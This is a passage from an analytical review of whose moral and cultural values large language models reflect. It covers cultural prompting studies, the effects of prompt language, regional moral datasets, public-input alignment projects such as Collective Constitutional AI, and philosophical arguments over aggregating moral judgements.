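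Kan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Representation Bias and Alignment Divergence in Large Language Models*, report that Western models put autonomy first and Chinese models put harmony first. They attribute this to general training followed by human feedback, but comparing finished models can't separate those two causes. Christian and colleagues found much the same contrast between two American models, Llama and Gemma, which makes nationality look less important. However, the Chinese model Qwen leaned even further towards relationships than Gemma, as Kan and colleagues would predict.

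Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026), in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, tested whether models' answers best match those of people in their home countries. They told an American, a Polish and a Chinese model to answer as 63 kinds of people, defined by country, sex, age and education. They asked each kind of person 100 times how important God is in their life, on a scale from 1 to 10. The human answers came from the World Values Survey, with Slovakia standing in for Poland, which the latest wave didn't cover. The table gives the Wasserstein distance between the model's answers and the survey's, divided by its maximum of 9, so 0 is a perfect match.

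| Model | American respondents | Slovak respondents | Chinese respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B (United States) | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.20 |
| Bielik 11B (Poland) | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| Qwen3 4B (China) | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.44 |

No model did best on its own country, and Qwen did worst on China. This is a single question about religion, put to small models that were imitating people rather than giving their default answers. One of the figures also looks wrong. The paper describes Gemma as answering 7 for nearly everybody, while the Chinese average is 2.8. The distance between two sets of answers can't be smaller than the gap between their averages, so Gemma's score for China should be at least

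(7 − 2.8) / 9 ≈ 0.47

and not 0.20. Either the description or the number must be mistaken.

Czolgowski and Iyasele suspect that human feedback taught Qwen to give religion a respectful 7 or 8. That is plausible, but they didn't test Qwen's base model, the obvious check.

They then trained Bielik on how its five worst-matched groups, all American, had answered other survey questions, leaving out any about religion. On the question about God, its distance from those five groups fell by an average of 17%. Its distance from Slovaks fell by 10%, but its distance from Chinese respondents rose by 50%. The five worst-matched groups were now all older Chinese people, although the average distance was still slightly larger for Americans as a whole (about 0.28) than for Chinese respondents (0.25). The training seems to have made Bielik's answers more religious for everyone. The same method failed on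 Qwen, which ended up further from most of the Chinese groups it was supposed to match.

Bielik's training used 1,180 examples and took less than 14 minutes. If so little training can change which groups a model fits worst, the nationality of its maker can't constrain that very firmly.

### Written principles

Developers also write down how their models should behave. OpenAI's Model Spec, revised in October 2026, makes faithfulness to human intent its foundation. Within OpenAI's limits, a model should serve what people value, and normally treat their instructions as the best evidence of it. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models sets a strong default of respecting basic norms that most people share. Where moral traditions disagree, it favours conduct that a wide range of people could accept.

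Neither OpenAI's Model Spec nor Anthropic's constitution names a population whose moral views the model should follow. The Model Spec leaves much to the individual user, and the constitution defaults to something like a core of widely shared norms. But each company still decides where the limits are and which norms count as widely shared, as we would expect if the lean comes from the developers.

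The effect of these documents on moral answers is hard to measure from outside, because companies don't release versions of a model trained with and without them. There is some evidence that a developer can change a model's behaviour while everything else stays the same. According to Waight and colleagues, xAI acknowledged that a change to Grok's response software had steered the chatbot towards a particular political topic. The web text and ratings behind Grok presumably hadn't changed.

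### How much comes from scraped moral judgements

Scraped moral judgements, such as AITA verdicts, probably have only a small influence on how today's chatbots answer moral questions. The models in *Value Drifts* acquired new stances from ordinary example conversations, without any value dataset. On unseen AITA posts, GPT-4 matched the top comment slightly less often than it would have by always answering "not at fault". A model that had learned its morality mainly from the forum should have done better.

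The judgements could still have an indirect influence through general training. The AITA archive that Hou and colleagues used has 456,200 posts, about 70 times the number of scripted articles that changed Llama 2's answers about China. In a normal training run, those posts would be mixed with billions of other pages, many of which also praise and blame people, so their separate effect could be anywhere from negligible to moderate. A fairly direct test would be to train a small model on an open training set with and without AITA, r/confessions and advice columns, then give both versions the same post-training. If their verdicts on everyday quarrels were nearly the same, the forum's contribution would be close to zero.

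## Whether prompts, languages or new data change the result

Naming a country in a prompt usually brings a model's answers closer to those of people in that country, but often not very close. Asking in the local language helps less, and sometimes makes the match worse. Several teams have gathered judgements from people whom the older datasets missed, but few have checked whether training a model on those judgements makes its answers more like those people's.

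A prompt can only draw on what a model has already learned about a people, and it can't help users who don't think to write it. New data could in principle change the model's default answers.

### Naming a country

Cultural prompting means telling a model to answer as a person from a named country or group would. In the best-known early test, *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2024) put ten survey questions to five of OpenAI's GPT models and placed the answers on a map of 107 countries and territories. One axis runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from a concern with survival to a concern with self-expression (EurekAlert!, *ChatGPT cultural values map*). By default, the models' answers landed near those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. When the prompt named a country or territory, the three newest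 models' answers moved closer to that place's position for 71–81% of the places on the map.

That leaves between 20 and 31 places where naming the country didn't help. Some improvement would also be expected by chance, since a small random shift would bring a model closer to nearly half of the places. Still, the result has held up reasonably well. *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (2026) repeated the test on open models and found that naming a country reduced the mismatch for many countries. Using a program to search for better prompt wording reduced it further in several cases.

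#### Three ways to mention Egypt

In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) tested whether it matters how a prompt indicates the country. They asked four models 101 questions from the World Values Survey in 13 combinations of language and country, such as Arabic for Egypt and Spanish for Mexico. They used four prompts. One contained only the question in the local language, and the other three added a sentence that mentioned the country.

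The table shows how much each prompt narrowed the gap between a model's answer and the spread of people's answers, compared with asking in English without naming a country. The gap was scored from 0 to 1, mostly with the Wasserstein distance. A minus sign means the model's answers moved further from people's.

| Prompt | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
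| Local language only | −0.005 | −0.010 | 0.012 | −0.034 |
| "I am from Egypt" | 0.007 | 0.018 | 0.038 | −0.007 |
| "Answer as if you are from Egypt" | 0.031 | 0.019 | 0.059 | 0.020 |
| "How do you think someone from Egypt would answer?" | 0.073 | 0.019 | 0.075 | 0.034 |

Asking for a forecast worked best for every model except Claude, for which all three ways of mentioning the country worked about equally well. Gemini's lead over GPT-5.4 is doubtful, because Gemini gave usable answers to only 79% of the forecast questions, compared with 97% for GPT-5.4. Many of Gemini's refusals were in Arabic, where the gains were otherwise large.

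GPT-5.4's forecasts cut its average gap from 0.343 to 0.270, or by about a fifth. The gap could never have reached zero, because each model gave one answer and people within a population give different ones. If a country splits 62–38 on a yes-or-no question, even the better answer leaves a gap of 0.38. The forecasts may therefore have removed much more than a fifth of the avoidable error.

The same arithmetic explains why the models' answers moved much more than they improved. GPT-5.4's answers shifted by an average of 0.261 when it forecast, more than three times the improvement. If 60% of a country says "yes", a model that switches from "no" to "yes" moves by 1 but narrows its gap with the country by only 0.2, from 0.6 to 0.4.

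The gains were largest for countries whose people differ most from the models' default answers, such as Jordan, Egypt, India and China. For Britain, Canada and the United States, GPT-5.4 gained 0.025 or less, and Qwen's forecasts were worse than its default answers. GPT-5.4 also gained more on questions about religion and science (0.187) than on those about morality and general outlook (0.076). It did badly on trust in institutions, overestimating Indians' trust and missing the high trust that Chinese respondents report. The models seem to capture broad, well-known contrasts much better than finer ones.

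Models built for a particular language did no better. When Jais, an Arabic model, forecast Arab respondents' answers, its answers moved slightly further from theirs (−0.022), while those of all four large models moved closer. The Hindi model Airavata roughly tied with Claude on India. These local models are far smaller than the others, so local training may still help, even though it didn't make up for the difference in size.

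#### Who gets simulated well

An average gain can hide the fact that some countries start much further behind. Jian, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation*, had nine open models imitate 2,420 groups of people in 59 countries, each defined by country and two other traits, such as age and income. Their accuracy score is 1 when a model's spread of answers matches the group's exactly. They then measured inequality between countries as

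σ/μ

where μ is the average of the countries' accuracy scores and σ is their standard deviation. If every country is equally well matched, the result is 0.

The models' accuracy varied systematically between countries, but the inequality was not enormous. They imitated people in Australia, North America and Europe best, and people in countries such as Egypt, Jordan and Iraq worst. For most models, accuracy rose with national income and internet use. GLM-4-9B, a Chinese model, had the highest average accuracy (0.739) and an inequality of 0.0486, or a standard deviation between countries of about 0.036.

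Jian and colleagues say that GLM's answers drift towards American ones when it imitates Iraqis, and on more than half of the questions they were closer to the American answers. Their example fits this description less well. Over 95% of Iraqis and about 60% of Americans say they trust their family completely, but GLM put the figure at around 40% for both. This is wrong about Americans too, and it looks more like an inability to produce near-unanimous answers than a tendency to give American answers for Iraqis.

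The most effective prompt in this study also told the model how the same group had answered three related questions. It raised accuracy for nearly every model, and one version cut GLM's inequality almost in half, to 0.0255. But the method can't replace surveying a group, because it predicts Iraqis' answers to one question, for example, from answers Iraqis have already given to others.

### Forecasts that turn into stereotypes

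A model's answers can shift in the right direction and still misrepresent a people. *Do AI Systems Accurately Estimate Moral Diversity Around the Globe?* (Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues, 2026) compared models' estimates of moral values in 48 nations with the answers of 90,802 people. The researchers asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o how the average person in each country would answer the newer, six-part Moral Foundations Questionnaire, and repeated every question ten times, according to *Scientists tested AI's moral compass* (Dolan, 2026). They ran similar tests on Llama and Gemini models.

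The models overestimated how much Americans, Canadians and Australians care about moral matters and underestimated how much Nigerians, Moroccans and Indonesians do. The errors were largest for the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa. The models also underestimated concern for purity and equality in most nations. Zewail and colleagues compare the pattern to people's common mistake of seeing groups like their own as more virtuous than outsiders.

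Part of the error may come from how people in some countries tend to choose high numbers on almost any scale. A model may simply have misjudged how Nigerians fill in questionnaires. A second questionnaire, based on a different theory of morality, gave the same result in 63 countries, but this tendency would affect both questionnaires.

Language doesn't explain the errors. The team surveyed another 4,666 people in nine countries in their own languages, including Arabic, Spanish and Urdu, and questioned the models in the same languages. The models still underestimated the moral concern of non-Western populations. Most of the tests used GPT-4o and older models, so the size of the error in newer models is unknown.

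Asseri and Asseri (2026), in *Calibrated to Whom?*, found that JEV, a model made by TypeSafe AI and released in September 2026, both exaggerated and underestimated differences between Saudis and Americans. JEV returns a probability for each answer option instead of writing text. The researchers had JEV answer 24 questions about work and life as 12 kinds of Saudi and 12 matching kinds of American, then compared the difference between the two sets of answers with the published difference between the countries.

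In English, the difference in JEV's answers covered 87% of the published one in the right direction. But it also strayed a long way to the side, by 61% of the published difference. The total error is

√(0.13² + 0.61²) ≈ 0.62

It is as if someone set out to walk 100 metres north and ended up 87 metres north and 61 metres east, which is 62 metres from the target. JEV made the gap in indulgence, meaning how freely people pursue enjoyment, nearly three times as large as the published scores do. It also made the Saudis less oriented towards the long term than Americans, when the published scores put them slightly ahead. (Those scores come from different periods and samples, so they are only a rough standard.)

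### Describing a people and applying its morality

A model may correctly predict how most Jordanians would judge a daughter who stops speaking to her mother, and still apply a Californian idea of family duty when it advises a woman in Amman about her own quarrel. Most studies of cultural prompting measure how well models predict such judgments, but people who consult a chatbot about their own lives depend on the values it applies in its advice.

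Wedgwood and colleagues found that saying "I am from Egypt" (or whichever country applied) changed GPT-5.4's answers by an average of 0.166, but brought them only 0.007 closer to the answers of people in that country. The improvement was ten times as large when they asked the model to forecast those people's answers, so the model had information that it didn't use when a person merely mentioned where they were from.

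It is less obvious whether the model should have used the national view. A secular Egyptian who mentions her nationality may not want the average Egyptian's view of her conduct. Most variation in moral views lies within countries, so a model that always switched to the national view would often be wrong about the user. Wedgwood and colleagues take no position on this.

Without a persona, JEV's answers also stayed closer to its American answers than to its Saudi ones. Along a line from its American personas (0) to its Saudi ones (1), they fell at 0.08 in English and 0.06 in Arabic. But they also lay well off that line, so JEV wasn't simply answering as an American.

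*Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026) raises the further possibility that a model's answers to a cultural prompt may show only that it follows instructions, not that it has adopted the culture's values. This hardly matters to someone using the model to predict survey answers, but it matters a lot to a developer who wants the model to give sound advice in Amman without being told each time whose norms to consider.

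### Changing the language

Models that learned Arabic from people who write it might express those people's values when asked a question in Arabic. *LLMs and Cultural Values* (2025) tested this with 63 survey questions, 11 languages and ten models, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek. Some prompts changed only the language, some named a culture in English, and some did both.

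For each question, the researchers checked whether the models' answers rose and fell from country to country as people's did. On the World Values Survey questions, changing only the language gave an average correlation of 0.23, naming the culture in an English prompt gave 0.44, and doing both gave 0.38. The three approaches ranked in the same order on a second questionnaire. Changing the language altered the answers about as much as naming a culture did, but much of that change was unrelated to how the countries differ.

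Even when the prompt named the culture, the models' answers repeatedly reflected the values of the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan. The next table compares the models' overall pattern of answers to 23 questions with the patterns of two human populations.

| Asked in English to answer as someone from | Correlation with people there | Correlation with Americans |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 0.92 | 0.79 |
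| Egypt | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| Russia | 0.46 | 0.65 |
| China | 0.43 | 0.75 |
| Turkey | 0.32 | 0.72 |
| India | 0.20 | 0.72 |

When a model played an Indian, its answers matched Americans' answers much better than Indians'. Egypt is a partial exception, but models playing Egyptians still matched Iranians (0.67) and Turks (0.62) better than they matched Egyptians. Their answers seem to reflect a general idea of the Middle East.

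Japan is probably among the four countries that the models match best because Japanese people's answers to these questions happen to resemble those of Germans, Americans and the Dutch, not because of the training text. A model that leans towards one of these countries will therefore appear to lean towards all four. Llama's developer had tuned it for Hindi and Portuguese but not for Dutch or Japanese, yet it matched the Netherlands and Japan better than India and Brazil.

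The remedy was weakest on some of the topics where populations disagree most. Average ratings of homosexuality varied between countries with a standard deviation equal to 59% of the mean. The models' ratings varied by only 10% when the language of the prompt changed, and by 29% when an English prompt named the culture. For abortion, people's ratings varied by 45%, compared with 7% for the models when the language changed and 18% when the prompt named the culture. On these two questions, naming the culture restored at most roughly half of the human variation, and translating the question restored very little.

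#### Fluency and fit

Making models better at languages other than English may not solve this problem. In *Multilingual != Multicultural*, Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025) compared Google's Gemma models of different sizes and successive OpenAI models in Danish, Dutch, English and Portuguese. They found no consistent link between how well a model handled a language and how well its values matched those of the people who speak it. All four languages are European and have plenty of text online, so a shortage of material can't explain the result.

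Aksoy (2025), in *Whose Morality Do They Speak?*, gave four models the revised Moral Foundations Questionnaire in eight languages, including Arabic, Farsi, Japanese and Russian. The models' moral scores changed considerably with the language, so they don't simply translate one fixed morality. But a change in score doesn't necessarily bring a model closer to the scores of people who speak that language.

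In *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) had 11 models write passages instead of answering questionnaires. They asked for supporting, opposing and neutral passages on 14 topics in 16 languages, then measured where the neutral ones fell between the other two. Language accounted for 62% of the systematic variation and the choice of model for 12%. The shifts between languages matched the cultural values of their speakers no better than chance. All the models shifted in similar ways, possibly because they received the same translated phrases, so an odd translation would affect them all.

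The 62% also needs some context. Only 12% of the total variation was systematic, so language accounted for about

0.62 × 0.12 ≈ 0.07

or 7% of it. Nearly all the rest came from how the researchers worded each request.

In Jian and colleagues' study, prompts in Chinese, Arabic and Spanish generally improved accuracy, though the Llama 3 models got worse in Arabic. In one example, Qwen2.5-72B was asked to imitate Jordanians choosing between freedom and security. About 90% of real Jordanians choose security. The model put all of its probability on freedom when asked in English, but 79% on security when asked in Arabic. Jian and colleagues picked this example because Jordanians and Americans differ so sharply on it, so it shows that language can have a large effect, not that it usually does. For half of the eight models, the gains went mainly to particular language groups, which shifted the inequality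 between groups instead of reducing it.

#### Claude in twenty languages

The studies above used questions that researchers wrote. Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages*, published in July 2026, examined ordinary use. Its researchers sampled 309,815 conversations in which people gave Claude a subjective task, spread evenly over three models and the 20 most common languages on Claude's website. Claude marked which of 339 values, such as encouragement or accuracy, its own answers expressed. The researchers then reduced these values to four scales and controlled for the topic, the task and the values that users expressed.

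The largest difference between languages was on a scale from warmth to rigour. Claude leaned most towards warmth in Hindi and Arabic, where it joked more and affirmed people's ideas, and most towards rigour in English and Russian, where it challenged assumptions and asked for evidence. People who ask about the same business plan in Hindi and in Russian could therefore get different impressions of how good it is.

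This is some of the best evidence on default behaviour, because nobody had asked Claude to imitate anyone. But it is mostly about manner. Someone can be warm or blunt while telling a woman that she owes her mother a phone call, and the four scales don't measure whether Claude thinks she or her mother was in the wrong. They also capture only 15% of the variation in the values that Claude expressed. The researchers didn't compare Claude's Hindi answers with the values of Hindi speakers. They also don't know what in the training data causes the differences, or how much of the variation is desirable, since politeness norms differ between languages.

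### Moral datasets written elsewhere

Takeshita and Rzepka (2025) built *JETHICS*, a set of 78,000 Japanese examples, using the same methods as ETHICS rather than translating it, which would have kept the American labels. GPT-4o scored about 0.7 on it and the best Japanese model about 0.5, so a local model again did worse than a large American one. Because the categories still come from ETHICS, the dataset can show where Japanese labels differ within an American scheme, but not whether Japanese annotators would have divided morality into those categories.

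*CMoralEval* (Yu, Leng and colleagues, 2024) departs further from the American model. Its roughly 30,000 Chinese test items, about half of them dilemmas, draw on a television programme about moral conduct and on newspapers and academic papers. The items are sorted by principles from traditional Chinese culture and modern Chinese society, and no sample of the public decided which answers were right. Since the state controls China's broadcasters and newspapers, the labels may lean towards the morality that Chinese institutions teach, which isn't necessarily the one people apply in everyday life.

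Both datasets serve mainly as tests. They can show that a model's judgements differ from Japanese or Chinese labels, but they change a model only if somebody trains it on them.

### Asking wider publics

Four larger projects have collected people's views on how a model should behave. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) records people's ratings of answers from 21 models. Meta's Community Alignment dataset, described in *Cultivating Pluralism in Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), contains almost 200,000 comparisons between answers. In *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024), Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, had members of the public write principles for a model. In 2025, OpenAI asked people to judge answers to contentious questions and compared their judgements with its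 Model Spec.

| Project | Who took part | Who was missing | What happened to a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 1,500 people born in 75 countries | People who can't hold a conversation in English | Its makers compared existing models |
| Community Alignment | People in the United States, India, Brazil, France and Italy | Africa, the Middle East and East Asia | Training picked up differing preferences better when the answers on offer were more varied |
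| Collective Constitutional AI | About 1,000 American adults | Everyone outside the United States | Less social bias, much the same politics |
| OpenAI's exercise | Over 1,000 people from several countries | Most of the world's countries | OpenAI edited its Model Spec |

PRISM covers the most countries, but it averages only 20 people per country, and fewer outside the United States and Britain, for which it has samples matched to the census. Even a random sample of 20 has a margin of error of about 22 percentage points on a yes-or-no question. PRISM can therefore show that people disagree about what a model should say, but it is poor evidence of what people in a single country, such as Kenya, think. Its participants also came from an online survey platform, so it shares some of the gaps of the older datasets.

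#### Raters can only choose from what they are shown

Community Alignment suggests that recruiting more people isn't enough if the answers they choose from are too similar. Zhang and colleagues first surveyed 15,000 people in representative samples from the five countries and found that their preferences varied much more than the answers of 21 leading models did. If all the answers are secular and individualist, a devout rater in India can only pick the least unsuitable one, and the data won't record what that person would have preferred.

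To solve this, the team generated sets of answers that deliberately differ from one another, and standard training methods then learned people's differing preferences significantly better. This fits the finding in *Value Drifts* that training on preferences hardly changes a model's stances when both answers in each pair take the same side. A company could therefore hire raters in a hundred countries, show them the usual answers, and end up with almost the same model.

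Jian and colleagues' results may partly reflect this. They trained five open models on preferences from either people or an AI system, and the training mostly did not bring the models closer to the 59 countries. However, the preferences came from an existing dataset about helpfulness and harm, which was not collected to represent a wider public.

Training on new text had a small positive effect. Jian and colleagues compared the original Llama 2 with versions given extra training in Arabic, Japanese, Russian, Serbian, Thai or Turkish. Average accuracy rose for all six language groups, as the narrow-public answer predicts. But the gain for Arabic speakers was only about 1.6%, and results varied from a 3.4% gain in Morocco to a 1.2% loss in Jordan. Arabic text comes from many countries, and training on it evidently doesn't teach a model the values of each one.

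#### A constitution from a thousand Americans

*Collective Constitutional AI* is the only one of the four projects in which a developer trained a complete chatbot on the public's views and compared it with an otherwise similar one. Participants wrote 1,127 statements, such as rules about honesty or fairness, and cast 38,252 votes on them. The software sorted people into two groups by how they voted. Huang and colleagues then favoured statements that both groups supported, using a score that multiplies the two groups' rates of agreement. A statement that 90% of each group accepts scores

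0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81

while one that 95% of one group and 40% of the other accept scores only 0.38. About half of the ideas in the resulting document overlapped with the constitution that Anthropic had written for itself.

The model trained on the public's document showed less bias than the one trained on Anthropic's document on a test covering nine social categories, such as age and disability. The two models performed about equally well on language and mathematics, and their answers to opinion-poll questions reflected much the same politics.

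The lack of political change is not very surprising, because multiplying the rates of agreement removes the statements that divide Americans, much as the 95% filter in ETHICS removes divisive posts. Training on the remaining statements is unlikely to change a model's position on divisive issues. Both models also started from the same general training. The experiment shows that public input can change a model's behaviour, but it was poorly suited to testing whether that input changes which part of the public the model resembles.

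OpenAI kept more of the decision to itself in its exercise. Participants ranked possible answers and explained their choices, and OpenAI looked for places where their rankings conflicted with the Model Spec. It reported broad agreement and adopted some, but not all, of the changes suggested by the disagreements. OpenAI did not publish a comparison of models before and after the edits, so outsiders can see that the public's views changed the document but can't tell whether they changed ChatGPT's answers.

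## Whether a value dataset ought to be representative

A representative sample can settle whether most Kenyans think something is wrong, but not whether it is wrong. Researchers who want to report a people's moral views need such a sample. It is much less clear that developers need one for a model that tells users what to do. People want everyone represented for several reasons, which support different designs, and most of these reasons don't support a single pool of world opinion.

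The same label in a value dataset can be a description of someone's view or a moral judgment, depending on how it is used. In Social Chemistry 101, "it is rude" records what one annotator wrote, but when a model outputs those words in reply to someone who asked for advice, they become a judgment of that person's conduct.

### The dispute over Delphi

The first Delphi paper, from 2021, called the system a model of descriptive ethics. Talat and colleagues object that a system which answers questions with "it's wrong" or "you shouldn't" prescribes behaviour, even if its makers call it descriptive. Someone describing a population expects conflicting judgements in the data and wants to keep them, but a system that gives one answer per question has to resolve them somehow.

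They also doubted that the data were diverse. The paper used the word 16 times, and they pointed out that it could refer to the moral views, the annotators or the examples. According to the paper, the judgements came from people "regardless of age, gender, or sociocultural background", but this at most describes open recruitment, and the paper gave no evidence of who took part. The examples were somewhat varied, since they came from five datasets, but all five relied on Reddit to some degree.

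Talat and colleagues' deeper objection is to averaging. In 1907 the statistician Francis Galton reported that the average guess in a contest to judge an ox's weight came very close to the true figure. Averaging could work there because the ox's weight didn't depend on the guesses. They call it a category error to treat morality the same way. Their example is prejudice against Roma people, which is the majority view in some parts of Europe, so an accurate average of opinion there would reproduce it. They compare the result to "populism without democracy", because the majority's view gains authority while nobody gets a chance to argue with it.

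The ox comparison proves a bit less than they suggest. They hold that discrimination against Roma is wrong whatever the majority thinks, so they too rely on a standard independent of current opinion. If that standard exists, people's judgements might still be evidence about it, even if the average isn't automatically correct.

Jiang and colleagues concede in their 2025 paper that Delphi isn't ready to guide anyone's everyday decisions, and they release Norm Bank without endorsing its judgements as correct. They base their defence on Rawls's 1951 procedure and his view that judgements and principles should correct each other. In this process, which philosophers call reflective equilibrium, a person revises whichever seems less credible until the two fit. Jiang and colleagues say that Delphi supplies only the half of this process that starts from judgements.

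To look for prejudice, Delphi's developers combined 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 kinds of people, in sentences such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi disagreed with 1.3% of the roughly 8,100 sentences, most often when they were about social class or wealth. When the sentences said that people *should* have the right, the figure fell to 0.2%. Some of the disagreements may therefore have reflected how the world treats poor people, which is the ambiguity that Talat and colleagues complained about.

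In one correction, the team took 78,131 questions from Delphi's public demonstration, many of them about race, gender and other identities. Annotators fixed the bad answers, and the team retrained the model on the results. Its failure rate on the rights test dropped to 0.7%. In another correction, the team added ten moral rules from the philosopher Bernard Gert, including rules against killing and deceiving. This version did 3.7% better on morally charged questions from the demonstration but 2.0% worse on Norm Bank.

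These results show that developers can push a crowd-trained model towards a principle. They are weaker evidence that the principles corrected the crowd, because annotators wrote the fixes for the retrained model, and a majority of five annotators decided the right answers to the morally charged questions. If a principle had led the model to a better answer than the majority's, that answer would have been counted as a mistake.

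### Rawls's judges and the internet's

Rawls gave principles a role in correcting people's judgements as early as 1951, though Jiang and colleagues date this role to his later work, from 1971. *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (Rawls, 1951) sets four tests for a principle, one of which is whether it can lead people, on reflection, to give up judgements that conflict with it.

The procedure also starts from a much narrower set of judgements than Norm Bank does. Rawls uses only the "considered judgments" of "competent" judges, and says this restriction helps to distinguish his method from a psychological or sociological study. A competent judge needs no more than normal intelligence, but must know the facts of the case, look for reasons on both sides, allow for personal prejudices, and be able to imagine each conflicting interest as if it were their own.

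Nothing in that list rules out Reddit users or annotators as people. The problem is mostly the conditions under which they judge.

| Rawls's condition | Annotators of Social Chemistry 101 | AITA commenters and voters |
|---|---|---|
| The judge has nothing to gain or fear from the verdict | Mostly met | Mostly met, apart from the wish for upvotes |
| The conflict is real, not hypothetical | Not met for the invented stories | Mostly met, if posters are honest |
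| Someone has looked into the facts, and everyone concerned could give their side | Not met, since annotators see one line | Not met, since only the poster speaks |
| The judge feels certain | Unknown | Unknown |
| Competent judges agree at other times and places | Rarely checked | Partly met by the 95% filter in ETHICS, though voters can see one another's verdicts |
| The judge isn't consciously applying a principle | Doubtful, since the task is to write a rule | Varies |

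The last condition prevents circular reasoning. Rawls wanted verdicts on particular cases so that a philosopher could look for principles that would explain them. If the judges had already applied a principle, a philosopher couldn't use their verdicts to test it. A rule of thumb such as "It is rude to run a blender at 5am" is itself a small principle, so the rules in Social Chemistry 101 are closer to the principles Rawls wanted to test than to the verdicts he would have tested them against.

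Jiang and colleagues mention in one sentence that critics have questioned the competence of the judges in research like this. They answer that earlier studies support such methods as a way to *describe* patterns of moral judgement. That seems right, but Rawls was looking for principles that could justify a decision, and for that purpose it matters a lot that the judges hear only one side of the story.

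Rawls doesn't ask for a sample in proportion to the population. He expects individual leanings to cancel out when many people judge many cases, and he warns against defining competence by race or class, as he thinks ideologies do. But he wants judges to understand the interests at stake, preferably from their own lives, which is a reason to include a broad range of judges, though not necessarily a proportional one. The AITA commenters whose age is known are mostly young, so few of those who judge a quarrel between a daughter and her elderly mother have been in the mother's position.

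### What representation would be for

#### Finding out what is right

Suppose that cruelty would be wrong even if everyone approved of it. People's judgements are then evidence about morality, and a broad sample is better evidence because it exposes mistakes that only one group makes. On this view, representation has no other value. If nurses understood duties to the dying better than other people do, they should make up a far larger share of a dataset on the subject than they do of the population.

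Weighing the ox showed how accurate the guesses in Galton's contest were, but no comparable measurement exists for moral judgments. Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that anyone who thinks a crowd gets better results needs a standard of "better" that doesn't come from the crowd. Crowds can also magnify errors. If 101 people judge independently and each has a 60% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 98% of the time, but if each has a 40% chance, that falls to about 2%. The long acceptance of slavery suggests that people can be more likely to be wrong than right about a moral question without knowing it.

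A defender of representative datasets can reply that philosophers and developers have no independent way to check moral judgements either, and that comparing groups is one of the few ways to notice a shared mistake. If 95% of one society and 20% of another approve of the same act in the same circumstances, many people in at least one of them must be wrong, and a dataset from only one society wouldn't reveal the disagreement. This is a good argument for collecting judgements from many groups, but it doesn't justify averaging them.

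#### Recording each culture's morality

If morality is relative to a culture, the same act can be right in one place and wrong in another. Takeshita and Rzepka, who built the Japanese dataset JETHICS, give the example of greeting someone with a kiss on the cheek, which is inappropriate in Japan but acceptable in many Western cultures. Pooling Japanese and French judgements might make the kiss look borderline, which it is in neither country. A relativist should therefore want a separate dataset for each culture rather than a world average.

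But cultures don't have clear boundaries, and people within a country differ a great deal. A Japanese dataset pools students in Tokyo with grandparents in villages, much as a world dataset pools Japan with France. And if a culture's majority decides what is right in that culture, anyone who wants to reform it is wrong by definition until most people agree with them.

Relativists can answer that a culture's morality might be what its members would accept after debate, rather than what most of them currently believe. Reformers often appeal to commitments their society already has. This answer is fairly convincing, but it makes a dataset much less authoritative, because counting labels no longer reveals the culture's morality.

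Takeshita and Rzepka accept this about their own labels. Even if the agreement of a whole society made an act right, they write, three or four people per example would not be enough to establish it. Suppose 60% of Japanese people accept some act. The chance that most of three randomly chosen labellers will reject it is

3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³ ≈ 0.35

or about one in three. Errors like this largely average out over a whole dataset, but they leave many individual labels on disputed acts on the wrong side.

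#### Giving people a say

On a third view, people should have a say in decisions that affect them. An American company whose chatbot advises Indians about marriage would therefore wrong them if no Indian had any influence over the chatbot, even if its advice was good. Baum calls this the procedural justification and compares it to the slogan "no taxation without representation". On the other two views, excluding people matters only because it makes the data worse.

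A dataset can represent people statistically without anyone having consulted them. AITA's voters thought they were judging a stranger's wedding plans. They presumably didn't know that their upvotes would become labels in ETHICS, and they had no say in how Hendrycks and colleagues counted them. The same problem would arise if someone scraped a perfectly proportional sample of humanity's posts. Talat and colleagues make a similar point about annotators, who lose control of their judgements once a model recombines them into new ones that no particular person holds or answers for.

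If the aim is for people to be heard, better scraping won't achieve it, but sampling can still have authority within a procedure that people accept. Courts choose jurors partly by lot, but jurors know what they are deciding, hear both sides, and give a verdict that the losing party can often appeal. The public exercises run by Anthropic and OpenAI have some of these features, since participants knew they were commenting on how a model should behave, although the companies decided what to do with the results.

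### Standing, measurement and aggregation

A developer who wants to match society's views still has to work out what they are. Baum argues that there is no single aggregate view, because the result depends on three choices: whose views count (standing), how to find out what each person's views are (measurement), and how to combine them (aggregation).

Suppose that 90% of group A and 30% of group B find some act acceptable. Group A wrote 80% of the judgements in a dataset, so the dataset reports an acceptance rate of

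0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78

In the population, however, group A is only 20%, which gives

0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.42

Reweighting the dataset to match the population turns a majority for "acceptable" into a majority against it, although nobody has changed their mind. The majority changes when group A's weight drops below one third.

The 42% figure, like the 78% figure, depends on particular answers to Baum's three questions. Other defensible answers reverse the verdict again, so it would be a mistake to call 42% the true figure and 78% the biased one.

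| Choice | Share who accept the act | Majority verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Count everyone once and ask for their opinion | 42% | Unacceptable |
| Change the standing: count only group A, because only they will use the model | 90% | Acceptable |
| Change the measurement: count people who do the act as accepting it, where half of B's objectors do it | 70% | Acceptable |
| Change the aggregation: give the two groups equal weight | 60% | Acceptable |

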